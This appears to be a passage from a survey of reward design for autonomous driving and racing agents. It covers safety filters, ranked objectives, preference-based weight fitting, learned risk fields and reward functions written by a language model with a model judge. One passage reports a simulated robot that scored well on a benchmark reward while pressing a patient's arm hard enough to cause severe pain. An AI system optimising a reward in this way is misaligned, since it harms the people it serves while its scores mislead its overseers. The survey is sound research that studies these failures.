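Both agents used deep Q-learning, a model-free algorithm, although the filter needs a model of how everyone moves. The penalised agent gained 1 point for finishing, and lost between 1 and 5 points for a collision and up to 0.05 points for each action. Each result comes from 10,000 simulated turns.

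| Situation | Policy | Collision rate | Average time steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Penalised | 0.63% | 22.7 |
| Pedestrian | Filtered | 0.00% | 17.2 |
| Car | Penalised | 0.20% | 14.8 |
| Car | Filtered | 0.00% | 22.4 |
| Car and pedestrian | Penalised | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Car and pedestrian | Filtered | 0.00% | 28.5 |

With only a pedestrian present, the filtered policy was safer and 24% faster. It took 52% longer with only another car and 28% longer with both. A hand-written rule for when to go was slower than the filtered policy in all three situations and had collision rates of up to 3.62%. The safety came from the filter, which also prevented every collision when the car chose at random among the permitted actions. Turning then took 76 to 87 steps, so the speed came from learning.

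Raising the penalty did not close the gap. The safest penalty that still gave a reasonable finishing time was 1.5 points, and at 5 points the car did not move. Parking was probably a local optimum. Counting only the two main reward terms, driving scores better than parking at a penalty of 5 as long as fewer than one turn in six ends in a collision, and the agent could evidently learn to collide much less often than that.

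The comparison favours the filter, because its model described the same simulator that the researchers used for testing, and the car always knew which way the other driver meant to turn. On a real road, the car would have to predict how other drivers behave, including which way they mean to turn. Ten thousand turns without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, and the threshold permits 1 in 10,000. At the threshold rate, a car that makes ten such turns a day could have a collision about every three years. Bouton and colleagues describe the threshold as an acceptable level of risk, but the designer still has to choose it.

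### Ranking the objectives

Strict ranking replaces the weights with an order of objectives, in which a lower objective only breaks ties.

A strict ranking can produce bad behaviour when two rules conflict. Suppose a designer ranks avoiding collisions first, staying behind solid lane markings second and making progress third. A car that meets a broken-down van beside a solid line will wait behind it indefinitely. If the designer moves progress above lane markings, the car will get past the van, but it will also cross a solid line to pass a slow tractor and save one second. Neither order gives sensible behaviour in both cases, because how much a delay matters depends on its length. The designer can write an exception for blocked lanes, but other conflicts will need their own exceptions.

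The designer also has to set a threshold below which the agent ignores differences in risk, and these differences can add up. If the threshold is one in a million and the car accepts the largest permitted extra risk in each of 1,000 manoeuvres, the total extra risk is about one in 1,000.

A weighted sum can imitate a strict order if the weights are far enough apart. Suppose a drive has 100 steps and the car can break any of four rules at each step. The weights must be at least 1, 101, 10,201 and 1,030,301 for one breach of a higher rule to outweigh all possible breaches of the lower rules combined. If breaches of the top rule are rare, an agent that learns from such a sum faces the noise that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe.

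### Fitting the weights to human comparisons

Human comparisons can narrow down a penalty weight, and comparisons between gambles are more informative than rankings of certain outcomes. If arriving is worth 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −w, ranking the outcomes in that order shows only that w is positive. But if a person would rather stay parked than accept a 10% risk of a crash, then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × w is below 0, so w must be above 90. If the same person would accept a risk of one in 1,000, w must be below 9,990. Further questions can narrow the range, though it is hard to have a firm preference between risks of one in a million and one in ten million. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their alignment score may mislead the designer if the stated preferences do not reflect what a person really believes.

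*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tests whether that score helps people tune weights from scratch. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simple simulation of a spacecraft landing between two flags. They all saw 15 pairs of video clips, which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and the return their current weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the alignment score.

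Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The group with the score also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups are so small that it is only moderate evidence. Tuning was still laborious, as people changed the weights about 44 times each with the score and 50 times without it.

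The researchers therefore had a program choose the weights. Counting agreements gives a learning algorithm nothing to follow when it changes a weight slightly, so they replaced the count with a smooth version:

score = average over all pairs of y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two drives, y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if the person prefers the second, and α sets how sharply the score responds. Tanh ranges from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends.

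The more common method, cross-entropy, converts the difference in returns into a probability that the person prefers the first drive, then chooses the weights that make the observed preferences most probable. The two methods differ most on pairs that the current reward ranks in the wrong order by a large margin. With α = 1 and a difference of 5 in the wrong direction, the correction to the weights is scaled by 0.99 under cross-entropy but by only about 0.0002 under the smooth score. Such pairs therefore have almost no effect under the smooth score, which protects it from mistaken labels.

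In Gran Turismo 7, the researchers used the smooth score to learn two weights of a racing reward, one for overtaking and one for collisions, and kept the others fixed.

| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, smooth score | 2.7 | Near 0 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | Near 0 |
| Timid, smooth score | 0 | 2.4 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 |

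With the aggressive weights from the smooth score, agents collided and left the track more often than with the default reward, but did not finish significantly higher. With the timid weights, they collided less, overtook less and finished lower. In a separate test of fast driving, using the smooth score raised the weight on progress from 1 to 7 and cut the average lap from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds.

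These results show that comparisons can move a collision penalty in the intended direction. The labels for the racing data came from lap times and counts of events such as collisions, not from people, so the results are not evidence about how people prefer a car to be driven.

The tolerance for mistakes could also be a weakness for safety. If the reward badly misranks a hazard that appears in only three of 200 comparisons, the smooth score may treat those three as noise. The designer still has to choose the terms to be weighted.

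### Learning which of two places is riskier

Comparisons can also replace the formula for risk. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to give every location around the car a risk value. Nobody can measure the true risk of a location, and formulas for it depend on hand-chosen coefficients, so the researchers taught the network only which of two locations is riskier.

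A program generates the comparisons from rules. It puts each location in the first of these classes that applies:

1. Another road user is likely to be there at the same time as the car.
2. The car's path and another road user's path cross there at different times.
3. Another road user will be there at some point.

A location in a higher class always counts as riskier than one in a lower class. Within a class, the program compares numerical scores and ignores pairs that are nearly equal. If location i is riskier than location j, the network's error is

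max(0, m − (risk of i − risk of j))

so the error disappears once the risk values differ by at least the margin m. The order of classes is strict, and it has the usual drawback: a location that barely qualifies for the first class outranks the most serious conflict in the second.

On 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, the system that learned the order completed 75.9% successfully, compared with 70.5% for a version trained to reproduce the numerical scores. The system that learned the order had a collision on 15.9% of routes, compared with 22.7% for the strongest existing system. This advantage depended on seeing four successive frames. With a single frame, it had a collision on 25.5% of routes, more than the existing system's 20.5%.

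The planner learned by imitating an expert driver, not from a reward, and the risk values influenced it only through the features that both parts of the network share. The experiment therefore does not show how a ranking of risks would work as a safety term. A reward would also need a measure of how much riskier one location is than another, because an agent has to weigh that difference against progress. The designer still chose the classes, their order and the thresholds, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their three classes do not cover every risk on a real road.

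*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) takes its comparisons from recorded safety-critical events instead, which reduces the need for hand-written measures of risk.

### Reward functions written by a language model

A language model can write the whole reward function, including the weights, from a description of the task. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, built a system that searches for a good reward in rounds. The task description was to win races while obeying the rules of motorsport and showing good sportsmanship. Each round has these steps:

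1. A language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o) writes ten reward functions as code, each a weighted sum of several terms.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with the preferences collected so far, according to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.
3. The system trains a model-free racing agent on each of the five.
4. A second model (GPT-4.1), the judge, compares every pair of agents, and the system ranks them by the results.
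5. A person watches the winning agent and writes comments, which go into the prompt for the next round.

After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent on the winning reward for five times as long as the agents in the search. They repeated the whole search ten times. Based on their figures for training GT Sophy, which they used for comparison, the shorter training runs in one search take about 40 days of machine time, or less if run in parallel.

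The judge receives video and data from the game, such as the positions and speeds of the cars. As a check, ten people who knew the game compared some of the same agents. They agreed with one another 79% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 74% of the time. It agreed with them 71% of the time when given only the game data and 63% when given only video, so it relied heavily on measurements that a camera would not supply.

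For the final test, an agent counted as valid if it spent no more time off the course or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Search method | Valid agents | Finished higher on average than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained rewards per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five trained rewards per round, with comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

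A few rounds of comments therefore replaced much, but not all, of the experts' work. The researchers set the limits on contact and on leaving the course separately from the search. Without a person involved, seven of the ten searches produced an agent that broke these limits. The whole group could drift towards rougher driving even when the judge ranked agents well, because the judge only picked the better of two.

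The weights were also a weak point, although the language model included terms for collisions and leaving the track in all 200 reward functions that Ma and colleagues analysed. When they adjusted only the weights of two poor rewards to imitate a good one, the agents finished in better positions, but one had more collisions than expected from the good reward. The filter probably helped little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to be reliable and each search collected at most 40.

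Later work suggests that elaborate search methods help less than their designers hoped. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems on simulated robots, none of them vehicles, and tests 30 design choices. Only four of the 30 clearly helped, and those four were simple, such as giving the language model a summary of the feedback.

High scores in these tests did not guarantee safe behaviour. One simulated robot scored well on the benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, and human ratings of whether the robots completed such tasks agreed only weakly with the benchmark. A judge that watches driving videos could also miss a hard jolt to a passenger. The designer has to choose which measurements the judge receives,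 which is close to choosing what the safety terms should measure.

### Rewards that suit only one learning algorithm

An automated search is a larger-scale version of the trial and error that all eight teams in the survey by Knox and colleagues did by hand, so it can overfit in the same way. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats an alternative under the algorithm and settings used to choose it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

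In their food-and-water task, for example, one reward gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 400,000 steps of training with this reward, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 were not hungry for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps, compared with 5,000 to 20,000 for agents with a discount factor of 0.99. With another reward, agents were not hungry for about 232,000 of a million steps under one common algorithm and 107 under another.

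The experts in the study added to the problem by shaping their rewards unnecessarily. All the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, yet 97% of the experts used a more complicated reward. The task is a small grid world, so the size of the effect in driving is unknown. But a collision weight tuned for one discount factor sets a different trade-off when the discount factor changes.

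Booth and colleagues point out that automated methods usually settle the reward before optimising the other settings, and their results suggest that searching for both together may be better. The search in Gran Turismo has a related risk because it chose rewards by how agents drove after a fifth of the full training. This could favour rewards that agents learn from quickly over rewards that lead to the best final driving. Before choosing a reward, a designer can check for this by training agents on the best few candidates for longer or with a second algorithm. With a model-based agent, changing the planning horizon would also be a useful test.

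A reward can also overfit to the scenes in which its designer tested it. *Inverse Reward Design* treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a final definition. The agent infers which aims would have led a designer to write that reward for the training scenes. In an unfamiliar scene, it plans cautiously, taking all of those aims into account. How much the agent can infer still depends on the scenes the designer chooses.

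*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a tool that looks for new scenes in which a draft driving reward may fail, so that the designer can revise it before deployment. In tests with simulated designers, the tool led to better rewards than choosing scenes at random or by which looked most difficult. In one scene, an almost empty road with two other vehicles, the draft reward caused the car to crash.
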